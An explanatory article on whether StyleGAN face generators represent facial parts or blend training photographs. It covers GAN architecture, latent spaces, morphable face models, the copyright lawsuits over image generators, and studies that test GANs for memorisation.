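# Do GAN face generators learn facial parts or blend photographs?

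## How a StyleGAN turns random numbers into a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn together from example images. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from the generator's images, and the generator learns from its classifications. StyleGAN is a family of GANs from the chip company NVIDIA. Its best-known models produce photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist.

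One common explanation of these portraits is that the generator blends or pastes together photographs from its training set. Another is that it has learned internal variables for eyes, noses, mouths and chins, and builds each face from them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what information reaches the generator during training and where in the network a variable for a mouth could be.

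### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random input z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is a real photograph. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

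V = average of log D(x) over real photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts the discriminator to make V large, by assigning high probabilities to photographs and low ones to generated images, and adjusts the generator to make V small.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. First the training program draws a batch of photographs and a batch of generated images, and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it tells them apart more accurately. Then it runs new random inputs through the generator and the resulting images through the discriminator. For each pixel of a generated image, it computes how a slightly lighter or darker value would change the discriminator's probability that the image is a photograph. These slopes, together called the gradient, are then traced back through the generator to give a slope for each of its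 weights, and the program adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

Only the discriminator receives the photographs. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) states that "the generator has no direct access to real images". Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, since no part of a training image goes directly into the generator's parameters.

Adversarial training excludes literal copying as a step in the procedure, but a network could still end up reproducing the photographs it trained on. The gradients carry information about the photographs, and training supplies many of them. When NVIDIA trained StyleGAN2 on its set of 70,000 faces, the discriminator processed 25 million images, so it processed each photograph about 350 times. The 2014 paper also proves that, in the ideal case, training ends when the generator's images have the same distribution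 as the data. With a finite set of photographs, a generator that reproduced exactly those photographs would meet this condition.

### Convolutions, feature maps and units

Inside the generator, an unfinished image is a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid, called a feature map, holds the values of one channel of a layer for that image, with one value per position.

A convolution makes a new stack of feature maps from an old one. To fill one position in a new map, it takes the 3×3 neighbourhood around that position in every old map, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds the results. Each new map has its own set of weights, used at every position, so it can respond to a local pattern wherever the pattern appears. StyleGAN then applies a nonlinear step that leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. Without that step, a series of convolutions would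 be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A unit is one channel across all positions of its feature map. Most of the later experiments read out or switch off units or the numbers that scale them.

### One face, from start to finish

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced the basic design in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Most research on facial parts uses StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. StyleGAN2 starts each face from z, a set of 512 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

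A small eight-layer network, called the mapping network, turns z into w, another list of 512 numbers. Karras and colleagues explained the purpose of this step in 2018. The distribution of z is fixed in advance. If the training photographs contain almost no long-haired men, the mapping from z to images has to curve so that this combination almost never appears, and a straight step in z then tends to change several properties of the image at once. The distribution of w is not fixed, so the mapping network can do the curving, which leaves less of it between w and the image.

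Their measurements fit the argument. Their style-based generator had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 5.06 without a mapping network and 4.40 with an eight-layer one. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image classifier, and lower is better. It is the field's usual measure of image quality, but it scores whole collections and doesn't show how any single face was produced.

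From w, learned weighted sums compute the style channels, one number for each feature map that enters a convolution. StyleGAN2 applies them by changing the convolution's weights. If a(i,j,k) is the weight that connects old feature map i to new feature map j at place k in the 3×3 window, and s(i) is the style channel for map i, then

a′(i,j,k) = s(i) · a(i,j,k)

Scaling the weights applied to a feature map has the same effect as scaling the map itself. A large value in a style channel amplifies that map's contribution to the next layer, and a value of zero removes it. A second step, demodulation, divides the weights that feed each new map by the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps the new map's strength roughly constant.

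A style channel is a single number that scales a feature map equally at every position, so it holds no information about location. If increasing one changes only the mouth, the localisation must come from the feature map or from what later layers do with that map.

The synthesis network, the part that produces the image, starts from a 4×4 grid with 512 channels rather than from z or w. The grid's 8,192 values were learned during training and are the same for every face. The first convolution acts on this grid. The network then enlarges the result to 8×8 by interpolation (upsampling) and applies two more convolutions. It repeats these two steps until the grid reaches 1024×1024, after eight doublings in all. There are 512 feature maps at each size up to 64×64. The number then halves with each doubling, leaving 32 at full resolution.

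After each convolution the network also adds a grid of random noise. In the original StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues generated each face with 100 different draws of noise and measured how much each pixel varied. Individual hairs, silhouettes and parts of the background changed, while identity and pose stayed the same. The constant, the weights and the style channels must therefore determine the shape of a nose, and only the style channels differ from one face to the next.

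At each of the nine grid sizes, another layer, called tRGB, converts the current feature maps into a red, green and blue image. StyleGAN2 enlarges these nine images to full size and adds them together to produce the finished portrait. All nine are layers of the same face at different levels of detail, and none is a photograph.

The full generator has about 30 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, or roughly 430 for each of the 70,000 training photographs. The photographs contain about 220 billion colour values in total, so the generator has far too few parameters to store them all uncompressed. But faces have a lot in common and photographs compress well, so these figures alone do not rule out that the generator stores typical pieces of faces or a few memorised portraits.

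### The latent spaces

Researchers can change a face at several points along this route. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) lists how many numbers the network uses at each, for a StyleGAN2 that produces 1024×1024 images.

| Space | What one point in it is | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input z | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output w, shared by all layers | 512 |
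| W+ | a separate w for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S (StyleSpace) | all the style channels | 9,088 |

Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 scale the feature maps entering the ordinary convolutions and 3,040 belong to the tRGB layers. In normal operation, all of them are computed from the same 512 numbers in w, so they do not vary freely. S allows precise edits, but changing one style channel by hand will usually create a combination that no w could have produced.

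Three operations on these spaces recur in the literature:

- Inversion is the search for the latent code whose generated image best matches a given photograph. A search in W+ finds a closer match than one in W, but Karras and colleagues warned in 2019 that it can also fit arbitrary images that ought to have no latent code at all.
- Style mixing feeds one w to the layers before some crossover point and a different w to the layers after it. The StyleGAN models also train on such mixtures, which discourages the network from relying on neighbouring layers having related styles.
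- Truncation pulls w toward its average w̄ by the formula w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ below 1. It gives up some variety for better average quality, and at ψ = 0 every face becomes the same "mean face".

The mean face is a single image generated from an average of latent codes. It is not a pixel-by-pixel average of photographs, though it can be mistaken for one.

### The training photographs

NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* dataset contains 70,000 face photographs at 1024×1024 pixels, all from the photo-sharing site Flickr and under permissive licences. Automatic filters pruned the collection, and crowd workers removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. For StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues doubled the set to 140,000 by adding a mirror image of each photograph.

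How the photographs are prepared is directly relevant to whether GANs learn facial parts. A software library called dlib finds landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. NVIDIA's script then rotates, scales and crops the photograph to put those landmarks in standard positions. In the finished dataset, the eyes are in nearly the same place in every photograph, though their position varies somewhat when the head is turned to one side.

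Aligning the photographs makes both explanations more plausible. Averages of aligned photographs still look like faces, and patches from different aligned portraits fit together more easily than patches from ordinary snapshots. A network could also learn to draw eye-like detail at a fixed spot on the grid without having any variable that represents an eye. Anyone interpreting evidence from FFHQ models has to allow for that possibility. NVIDIA also offers models trained on an unaligned version of the dataset, which allow a partial check.

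StyleGAN seems to need orderly data of this kind. *State-of-the-Art in the Architecture, Methods and Applications of StyleGAN* (Bermano, Gal and colleagues, 2022) reported that it works poorly on scenes whose objects have no particular location and has difficulty with whole human bodies.

### Three versions, and what came after

The original StyleGAN of 2018 applied its styles differently. It reset every feature map to zero mean and unit variance, then scaled and shifted it. It also grew during training, starting with small images and adding layers for larger ones. The resetting caused blobs like water droplets in the feature maps of nearly every image, and the growing sometimes caused teeth to stay aligned with the camera while the head turned.

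StyleGAN2 moved the scaling into the convolution weights, which removed the droplets, and trained all layers from the start. A new penalty encouraged equal steps in W to change the image by equal amounts. These changes, together with larger networks, lowered FID on FFHQ from 4.40 to 2.84. StyleGAN3 (2021) kept the mapping network and the styles but rebuilt the signal processing so that fine detail such as hair moves with the head instead of sticking to fixed pixels.

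GANs have since lost their lead to diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models, which turn pure noise into an image over many passes through a network. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these two families dominant for this kind of data. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability.

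The decline has not been complete. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified GAN called R3GAN. On FFHQ at 256×256 pixels, it reached an FID of 2.75 in one pass, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that takes 200 passes. R3GAN is less suited to studying facial parts than StyleGAN because its designers removed the mapping network and the style channels, so it has no W and no S. They also describe it as unsuited to image editing. Anyone looking for a mouth variable in R3GAN would have to search its units.

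Other recent GANs kept more of the old design. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) replaced the convolutions with transformer layers, the kind that language models use, but kept a mapping network and a w. Its model scored 2.18 in a single pass on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. By October 2026, Park and colleagues had reached 1.19 on the same test, also in one pass but without a discriminator.

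Rival image generators also use parts of the GAN approach. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a discriminator to improve an already trained flow model, cutting its unguided FID on ImageNet from 8.26 to 3.63. Two other one-step generators from 2026, Drifting and W-Flow, take the idea of a style input from StyleGAN. When Park and colleagues held that input fixed and varied only the remaining noise, the images barely changed.

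Researchers still routinely use StyleGAN2's faces. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) compares 70,000 of them with the 70,000 FFHQ photographs, training a separate real-or-fake classifier for each part of the face.

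## What learning facial parts and blending photographs would each mean

The public argument over these two explanations has mostly concerned image generators other than StyleGAN. In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and two related products. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they call Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool" and allege that it stores compressed copies of its training images and produces only mixtures of them.

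Defenders of the technology, whom Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) describes as tech enthusiasts, soon put up a rebuttal website called Stable Diffusion Frivolous. According to Metaphysic's *Stable Diffusion and Imagen Can Reproduce Training Data Almost Perfectly* (2023), they argued that the model learns general principles from pictures, much as a painter learns from other people's paintings. Metaphysic also quoted researchers who had just extracted over a thousand training images from diffusion models. The researchers thought a failed extraction might have refuted the idea that such models "copy and interpolate", but because theirs succeeded, they considered the question open.

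The courts have not settled the question either. According to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, in July 2023 the judge was inclined to dismiss almost all of the artists' first complaint but let them revise it. Their copyright claims are now going ahead against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the summary judgment hearing is on September 29, 2027, and there is no trial date.

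In November 2025 Britain's High Court ruled on a narrower point, rejecting the photo agency Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of the agency's pictures. The court held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model never had, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

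The parts view comes mainly from researchers who study how GANs work internally. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a GAN produces objects as "pure pixel patterns" or through internal variables that match the objects people perceive. They reported finding such variables in generators of rooms and churches. Wu and colleagues made a similar claim about StyleGAN2's style channels.

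The artists' claim is about where the content of a picture comes from, while these researchers' claim is about how the generator organises its variables, so the two don't quite contradict each other. For example, a generator could contain no photographs and still have no variable for a mouth.

### Five hypotheses

Let x(1), x(2) and so on be the training photographs, and G(z) the face that the generator makes from the latent code z. The two slogans then cover at least five hypotheses:

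- Retrieval: the latent code selects one stored photograph, possibly in compressed form, and the generator returns it, so that G(z) = x(k) for some k.
- Pixel blending: the generator takes a weighted average of photographs, pixel by pixel. Then G(z) = a(1)·x(1) + a(2)·x(2) + …, where the weights are never negative, add up to 1 and depend on z.
- Patch compositing: the generator fits together small pieces copied from different photographs, such as an eye from one portrait and part of a chin from another. One theory of convolutional diffusion models describes their images as mosaics of this kind.
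- Whole-face factors: the generator has learned variables that each change the entire face, such as age or pose, and none that belongs to a particular part.
- Part representations: the generator has learned variables that each track a facial part across different faces and help cause its appearance.

More than one of these can be true at once. A police photofit kit has a separate slot for the mouth, which the operator fills with a strip cut from a photograph, so the kit combines a part representation with patch compositing. Similarly, a GAN could memorise a few portraits and construct the rest, or use whole-face factors for pose and separate variables for the mouth.

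Learning facial parts and blending photographs are not the only possibilities. Information about the mouth could be spread over hundreds of units, with no small set that tracks it. A generator could learn skin and hair as textures and draw them wherever they fit. It could also warp photographs into alignment before blending them, which would make a clean test difficult.

### Blending pixels and blending features

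Imagine a single column of pixels running down the middle of a face. The skin has a brightness of 200, and the mouth is a dark band three rows tall with a brightness of 100. On face A the mouth is centred on row 60, and on face B it is centred on row 70. There are two ways to make a face halfway between them:

| Pixel rows | Face A | Face B | Average of the pixels | Average of the mouth positions |
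|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59–61 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 64–66 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 69–71 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 200 |

The pixel average has two mouths, each with half the normal contrast, and plain skin at row 65. A generator with a variable for the mouth's position can average 60 and 70 to get 65, then draw one mouth there at full contrast.

The same thing happens at other mixtures. At 30% of the way from face A to face B, the pixel blend has a mouth of brightness 130 at row 60 and a fainter one of brightness 170 at row 70, because blending pixels fades features in and out without moving them. The generator with the position variable has a single mouth at row 63.

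Both methods take an average, which is why the word "blending" causes so much confusion. Suppose the latent codes of the two faces are w₁ and w₂. The pixel average and the image made from the averaged code are

½G(w₁) + ½G(w₂) and G(½w₁ + ½w₂)

The two agree for every pair of codes only if G is linear, apart from an added constant. StyleGAN's generator has nonlinear steps, so it doesn't meet this condition.

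The artists' complaint contains both meanings. The lawyers at Joseph Saveri Law Firm reproduced a diagram from a 2020 paper on diffusion models that shows a pixel-by-pixel average of two portraits next to an average of their latent versions. They acknowledged that the pixel average looks like two translucent faces superimposed, while the latent average looks like a single convincing face. They then called the two methods "equivalent" because both derive new images from the source images. That may be a reasonable position in copyright law, but it doesn't explain how the latent method produced a face with one mouth from two portraits.

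Another of the lawyers' arguments fits badly with the word "collage". Stable Diffusion had trouble with the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream", which they attribute to a lack of training images that combine all three. But a collage could easily combine them from three separate photographs. A system that could only average entire images would struggle, so the example fits whole-image blending better than patch compositing.

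A single mouth at row 65 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the mouths are on rows 60 and 61, the pixel average has brightness values of 150, 100, 100 and 150 in rows 59 to 62, which looks like one slightly blurred mouth. NVIDIA's alignment of the FFHQ photographs makes such small offsets more common. A factor that lengthens the whole face might also have moved the mouth. The example can count against pixel blending, but it can't show that the generator has a variable specifically for mouths.

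### Photographs that bend before they blend

Long before GANs, researchers had found a way to blend photographs of faces without producing double mouths. Vetter and Troje (1995), in *A separated linear shape and texture space for modeling two-dimensional images*, observed that the average of two faces usually doesn't look like a normal face, because the features are in different places and averaging can combine a mouth with a nose into something that is neither.

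Their method starts with a reference face. For every pixel of the reference, an algorithm searches each other face for the matching point. The distances and directions to those points make up a face's shape. The brightness values at those points, moved back to their places on the reference, make up that face's texture. To combine two faces, the program averages their shapes and textures separately, then uses the average shape to move the average texture into place.

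Suppose the reference mouth is at row 64. Face A's mouth is displaced by −4 rows and face B's by +6, so the average displacement is +1 and the blended mouth is at row 65. Both textures have a brightness of 100 at the mouth, so their average is also 100. The result is a single sharp mouth, identical to the one from the generator with a mouth variable. But this program blends two photographs, and it has no mouth variable, only a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel of the reference face. Teaching slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe the general method of morphing as "warping + cross-dissolving".

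Blends of this kind can come close to faces that are not in the collection. Vetter and Troje took 50 faces and tried to rebuild each one from the other 49. Eleven of the rebuilt faces looked very similar to the original, and about as many looked very different. Most of the others looked similar, but people judged them to be a different person, largely because of tiny differences around the eyes. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had removed the hair, controlled the lighting, and picked 50 faces without visible matching errors from a set of 83. Even so, a new-looking face is not enough to rule out blending.

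Active appearance models also separate shape from texture. Cootes, Taylor and Edwards (2001) warped each training image until its marked points lined up with those of the average face, producing a "shape-free patch". They then built one statistical model of the shapes and another of the patches, and learned how the two vary together. To make a new face, the program generates a texture in the average shape and warps it into the desired shape (University of Manchester, *Combined Appearance Models*).

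Blanz and Vetter (1999), in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, extended the idea to three-dimensional heads. If S(i) and T(i) are the shape and texture of example head i, a new head has

S = a(1)·S(1) + a(2)·S(2) + … and T = b(1)·T(1) + b(2)·T(2) + …

These sums make sense only because every point on one head has a matching point on every other head. The survey *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019) lists this correspondence as one of the two key ideas behind such models. Without it, the sum would add the tip of one person's nose to another person's cheek.

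A later version of the model also has explicit parts. Blanz and Vetter (2003), in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*, used laser scans of 200 people and gave the eyes, nose, mouth and surrounding area separate sets of weights, so one person's scan could count heavily towards the nose and barely towards the mouth. The program then smoothed the joins between the regions. This model blends scans of real people and has separate variables for facial parts, but it did not learn those parts in training, because the researchers drew the regions by hand on the reference face.

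Wolfram's *XAI*, a video essay, proposes explaining StyleGAN through active shape and appearance models. On that account, StyleGAN would fall somewhere between blending photographs and learning parts, because it would have learned how faces vary in shape and in surface appearance. But an active appearance model receives marked points and has a built-in warping step. A StyleGAN2 generator has neither, so it would have to learn an equivalent using convolutions and style channels.

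### Eigenfaces and parts

Whether a model of faces has parts also depends on the arithmetic it is allowed to use. A simple linear model builds each face by adding up a fixed set of basis images:

face ≈ h(1)·B(1) + h(2)·B(2) + … + h(r)·B(r)

Every face uses the same basis images B but has its own numbers h. Principal component analysis (PCA) selects basis images that capture as much of the variation between faces as possible. These basis images are called eigenfaces, and many look like ghostly, distorted versions of a whole face. Both h and B can contain negative values, so one eigenface can add a feature that another cancels. As a result, a single eigenface often has no clear visual meaning.

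A well-known 1999 experiment compared PCA with two alternatives on 2,429 face images of 19×19 pixels, using 49 basis images for each method. Vector quantization, which represents each face by a single basis image, learned a set of typical whole faces. PCA learned eigenfaces. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in h or B, learned localised pieces, including several versions of mouths and noses.

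The ban on negative numbers explains why the same photographs produced parts under this constraint and whole-face patterns under another. If a basis image contains an entire face and only its mouth is useful, the model cannot subtract the eyes and nose. Small pieces that many faces can share are therefore more efficient.

StyleGAN has no such ban, since its convolution weights and the values in its feature maps can both be negative. If it learns parts, there must be another cause, perhaps the small windows of its convolutions or the way facial parts vary in the photographs. The experiment also gives a reason for caution when applying PCA to a generator's activations. Any patterns found that cover the whole face may appear partly because PCA tends to produce them.

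These older models also make the five hypotheses harder to distinguish. Each eigenface is a weighted sum of training photographs, with the average face subtracted from each, and some of the weights are negative. A generator that used eigenfaces would therefore combine whole-face factors with a form of pixel blending.

Non-negative factorization learns parts but fails the mouth test. Once its basis images are fixed, it is linear, so averaging the codes for faces A and B gives the pixel average of its reconstructions of the two faces, with two faint mouths. It has a separate basis image for a mouth in each position and no number that represents the position itself. A blend of warped photographs passes the test even though it has no mouth variable. The presence or absence of a double mouth therefore can't establish whether a model has parts.

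### What it takes to represent a mouth

"The network represents mouths" can mean several things, some of which are much harder to achieve than others. Five are worth distinguishing:

- Decodable: a probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can work out where the mouth is.
- Explicitly localised: a unit, or a small set of units, has high values where the mouth is and low values elsewhere, across many different faces.
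- Causally used: forcing those units off weakens or removes the mouth, and forcing them on strengthens it or makes one appear.
- Independently variable: someone can change the mouth and leave the eyes, nose and chin as they were. Researchers call a representation with this property disentangled.
- Reusable: the same variables can produce a mouth in a new position, with suitable lighting and skin around it.

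These are not quite steps on a ladder. A style channel, for instance, is not localised, but it could still control a mouth.

Decodability is the easiest of the five to satisfy, because every image generator has it. Let r be all the activations in one layer and f the rest of the generator, so that the image is x = f(r). If a program s can find the mouth in an image, then s(f(r)) finds it from the activations. Bau and colleagues also note that r "certainly" has the information about any object visible in the image, since it has everything needed to produce that image. They wanted to know how the layer encodes that information.

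The argument also applies to a generator that only retrieves photographs. Its latent code might be a number from 1 to 70,000, and a table listing the mouth position in each photograph would decode the mouth from that number perfectly, but no one would conclude that the number represents a mouth. A probe's success becomes informative when the probe could not easily compute or memorize the answer itself, for example because it can only take a weighted sum of the activations or because it learned from just a few labelled faces.

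Bau and colleagues' own standard for an explicit representation is stricter. They look for a set of units in a layer that an object at a given place mainly depends on. These units must both indicate where the object is and help produce it. A unit's activation might match the mouth's location closely across thousands of faces without affecting the mouth, because later layers either don't use that unit or get the same information from others.

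A generator that represents facial parts, rather than only whole-face factors, should be able to vary one part independently of the others, but it shouldn't have to do so for every change. A real smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so a generator that changed only the lips would be more disentangled but would draw worse smiles. It is more reasonable to require that the mouth can change by itself in the ways that real mouths do, such as in the fullness of the lips.

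Reuse matters because the alignment of faces in FFHQ may tie a generator's mouths to one spot on the grid. Its mouth units might be localised, causally used and even independently variable, yet fail completely to produce a mouth anywhere else. The generator would then have learned part of what people mean by a mouth, but not that a mouth is an object that can move.

### What each hypothesis predicts

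Experiments on face generators fall into a few kinds, and the hypotheses lead to different expectations for most of them:

| Test | Retrieval | Pixel blending | Patch compositing | Whole-face factors | Part representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the closest training photographs | A near-copy of the whole face | No near-copy, but a weighted average of photographs matches | Near-copies of small pieces only | No near-copy needed | No near-copy needed |
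| Move gradually between two latent codes | Sudden jumps between photographs | Features fade in and out, with ghosts midway | Pieces switch, often with visible seams | The whole face changes smoothly | Features move or change shape, some of them separately |
| Read parts out of the activations | Possible with a complex enough probe | Possible with a complex enough probe | Possible, but patch edges need not match parts | Possible, with the information spread out | Simple probes work, and some units follow one part |
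| Change a few internal values | A different photograph, or a damaged one | One photograph becomes stronger or weaker everywhere | A piece changes, whatever it contains | The entire face changes | The same part changes on many faces |
| Transplant a mouth from another face | No separate mouth to move | A ghost of the other face | The mouth arrives unchanged, with seams | The rest of the face changes too | The mouth adapts to its new face |
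| Examine the mistakes | Flaws copied from photographs | Blur and double edges | Neighbouring pieces that don't match | Distortions of the whole face | Missing, extra or mismatched parts |

These expectations apply to each mechanism in its pure form, and a generator that mixes them could give different results for different faces or layers. Several rows would also fail to distinguish blending after warping from learning parts. Blending after warping doesn't require a near-copy of the generated face among the photographs, and it moves features smoothly. If it has separate weights for each region, as Blanz and Vetter's 2003 model does, it can also change the mouth alone.

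The rows also differ in how much a result can prove. Failing to find a near-copy is evidence against retrieval for the faces tested, but it is little evidence for or against the other mechanisms. Changing internal values is a stronger test of part representations because it can show that a variable affects the mouth across many faces without changing the eyes. Mistakes are the hardest to interpret. Two eyes of different colours could come from two photographs, or from a generator that has a separate variable for each eye and has not learned to coordinate them.

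## Comparing generated faces with the training photographs

If StyleGAN retrieved or blended its training photographs, the faces it generates should resemble those photographs more closely than photographs it wasn't trained on. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network.

### How much a generator can store

The 70,000 photographs in FFHQ take up about 220 GB uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel. StyleGAN2's parameters take up about 120 MB at four bytes each, enough to store 38 of the photographs uncompressed. An equal share for each of the 70,000 would be 1.7 kB, about the size of an uncompressed 24×24 colour thumbnail.

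The generator's parameters can't hold all the training photographs, even compressed. Each photograph would have to shrink about 1,800-fold, far more than ordinary photo compression allows without ruining a portrait, and the compressed photographs would still take up every parameter.

Reusable fragments need much less space. A 64×64-pixel patch takes up about 12 kB, so 120 MB could hold nearly 10,000 patches uncompressed and several times as many with compression. Some parameters would have to select and join the pieces, but several thousand eyes, mouths and bits of skin could still produce an enormous number of faces, so the storage limit doesn't rule out patch compositing.

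### Searching for the nearest photograph

The most direct test is to search the training set for the photograph closest to a generated face. The result depends on how the search measures closeness. The simplest measure, Euclidean distance, takes the difference between two images at every pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

This measure can miss an obvious copy. The column of pixels in the earlier example has skin of brightness 200 and a mouth of brightness 100 that is three rows tall. If a generator copied this column but placed the mouth three rows lower, the copy would differ from the original by 100 in six rows, and the squared differences would add up to 60,000. A column of skin with no mouth would differ in only three rows, for a total of 30,000, so the search would rank it as the better match.

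*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem with real portraits. Pixel distance was surprisingly good at finding photographs with the same pose, but flipping an image from left to right could make the search fail. For StyleGAN2, a search that leaves out the mirrored training photographs could therefore miss half of any copies.

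Pixel distance can easily miss a copy, so finding a match is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) chose pixel distance for that reason. They trained StyleGAN2 and another GAN, BigGAN, on small random subsets of three datasets (celebrity faces, flowers and bedrooms). They generated 1,024 images from each trained model and counted how many were nearly identical to a training image. With small enough training sets, GANs produced almost exact copies under their normal training procedure, and the proportion of copies fell as the sets grew.

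The StyleGAN2 experiments on faces used subsets of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 photographs. FFHQ is almost nine times as large as the biggest subset, so applying the trend to it takes some extrapolation. Feng and colleagues describe the decline as exponential, but their formula is exponential in an estimate of the dataset's complexity, which grows with the logarithm of the number of photographs. The decline is therefore a power law in the number of photographs, which approaches zero more slowly than an exponential.

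Copying can also happen with larger training sets. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, generated 50,000 images with StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited training data. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They ranked the generated images by similarity to training images, once by an adjusted pixel distance and once with a network designed to detect copies, and examined the 250 closest pairs from each ranking by eye. They found exact copies and also partial ones, which reproduce something like an object or a layout but not the whole picture.

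CIFAR-10 is much easier to memorise than FFHQ. Its pictures are only 32×32 pixels, so all 50,000 take up about 154 MB uncompressed, not much more than the StyleGAN2 face generator. The training images that were copied exactly also tended to have a low "local intrinsic dimension", the number of independent ways an image can change and still belong with the rest of the data. Simple pictures and duplicated pictures have low values. A detailed portrait can vary in many more ways. Ross and colleagues also note that researchers consider GANs less prone to memorisation than diffusion models, except on small datasets. Even so, their result shows that a StyleGAN2 model can copy, so experiments are needed to show that it does not do so on FFHQ.

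### Searching for the nearest generated face

In their 2019 study, Webster and colleagues turned the search around. For a given photograph y, their program adjusted the latent code z to make the generated face as close to y as possible, by minimising

‖G(z) − y‖²

Inversion can test for memorisation by comparing how closely a generator can match its training photographs and photographs from outside the training set. A generator that has memorised its training photographs should match them more closely. The new photographs provide a baseline that an ordinary nearest-neighbour search lacks.

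The team trained three GANs on 26,000 celebrity portraits and held back other portraits for comparison. One of the GANs was Progressive GAN, the NVIDIA model that preceded StyleGAN. To check that the test worked, they also used generative latent optimisation (GLO), which was likely to memorise its training photographs. GLO gives each photograph its own fixed random code and trains a network to reproduce the photograph from that code.

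| Generator | Training photographs | Median error, training | Median error, held back | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.94 |
| ResNet GAN | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 2×10⁻¹⁸ |
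| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed between the two sets of errors if both came from the same distribution. With 128 training photographs, GLO's median error was 33 times higher on new photographs than on the training ones. The three GANs had nearly equal errors on both. With 26,000 training photographs, GLO's errors were not significantly lower on those photographs than on new ones.

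These results are evidence against both retrieval and pixel blending with freely chosen weights. A generator that can average photographs in any proportion can reproduce one exactly by giving it all the weight, but Progressive GAN seems unable to do this for most of its training set. When the researchers searched for images that Progressive GAN had generated, the median error was 0.018, about half the error for its training photographs.

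The test is less sensitive to rare copying, since a dozen memorised portraits among 26,000 would barely change the distribution of errors. It also covered older GANs at 128×128 resolution, but not StyleGAN.

Webster and colleagues also hid part of a training photograph, or shrank it by a factor of 64, and searched for a generated face that matched what remained. The face that Progressive GAN produced had the right pose but belonged to a different person. A system that retrieved stored photographs would probably have returned the original.

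FID would not have revealed any of this. It failed to detect memorisation even in the GLO models that plainly reproduced their training photographs.

### Recognising people instead of photographs

A generator could also reproduce a person's likeness without copying any one photograph. Webster and colleagues saw something similar when a GAN trained on pictures of towers produced recognisable Eiffel Towers.

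Two years later, in *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021), Webster, Rabin and colleagues tested whether the original StyleGAN does the same with people. They trained it on a face dataset with hundreds of photographs of each person. They also trained a face-recognition network on different photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the GAN's training set. They then generated about 17,000 faces, used the network to match each one to the most similar of the 8,631 people, and picked out anyone who was matched more than 20 times.

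When StyleGAN was trained on 111 people, this method picked out 59 people, of whom 41 (69%) were in the training set. Random guesses would have been right about 1% of the time. When StyleGAN was trained on 880 people, the method picked out 21, of whom only three (14%) were in the training set, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Both training sets had about the same number of photographs per person, so they differed in the variety of people and in overall size.

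Even with a varied training set, the method still picked out people who appeared much more often than others. In another experiment, StyleGAN was trained on 20 photographs each of 2,000 people and 300 photographs each of 80 more. The method picked out 32 people, including 18 of the 80. Longer training also made the method more accurate, even after image quality had stopped improving.

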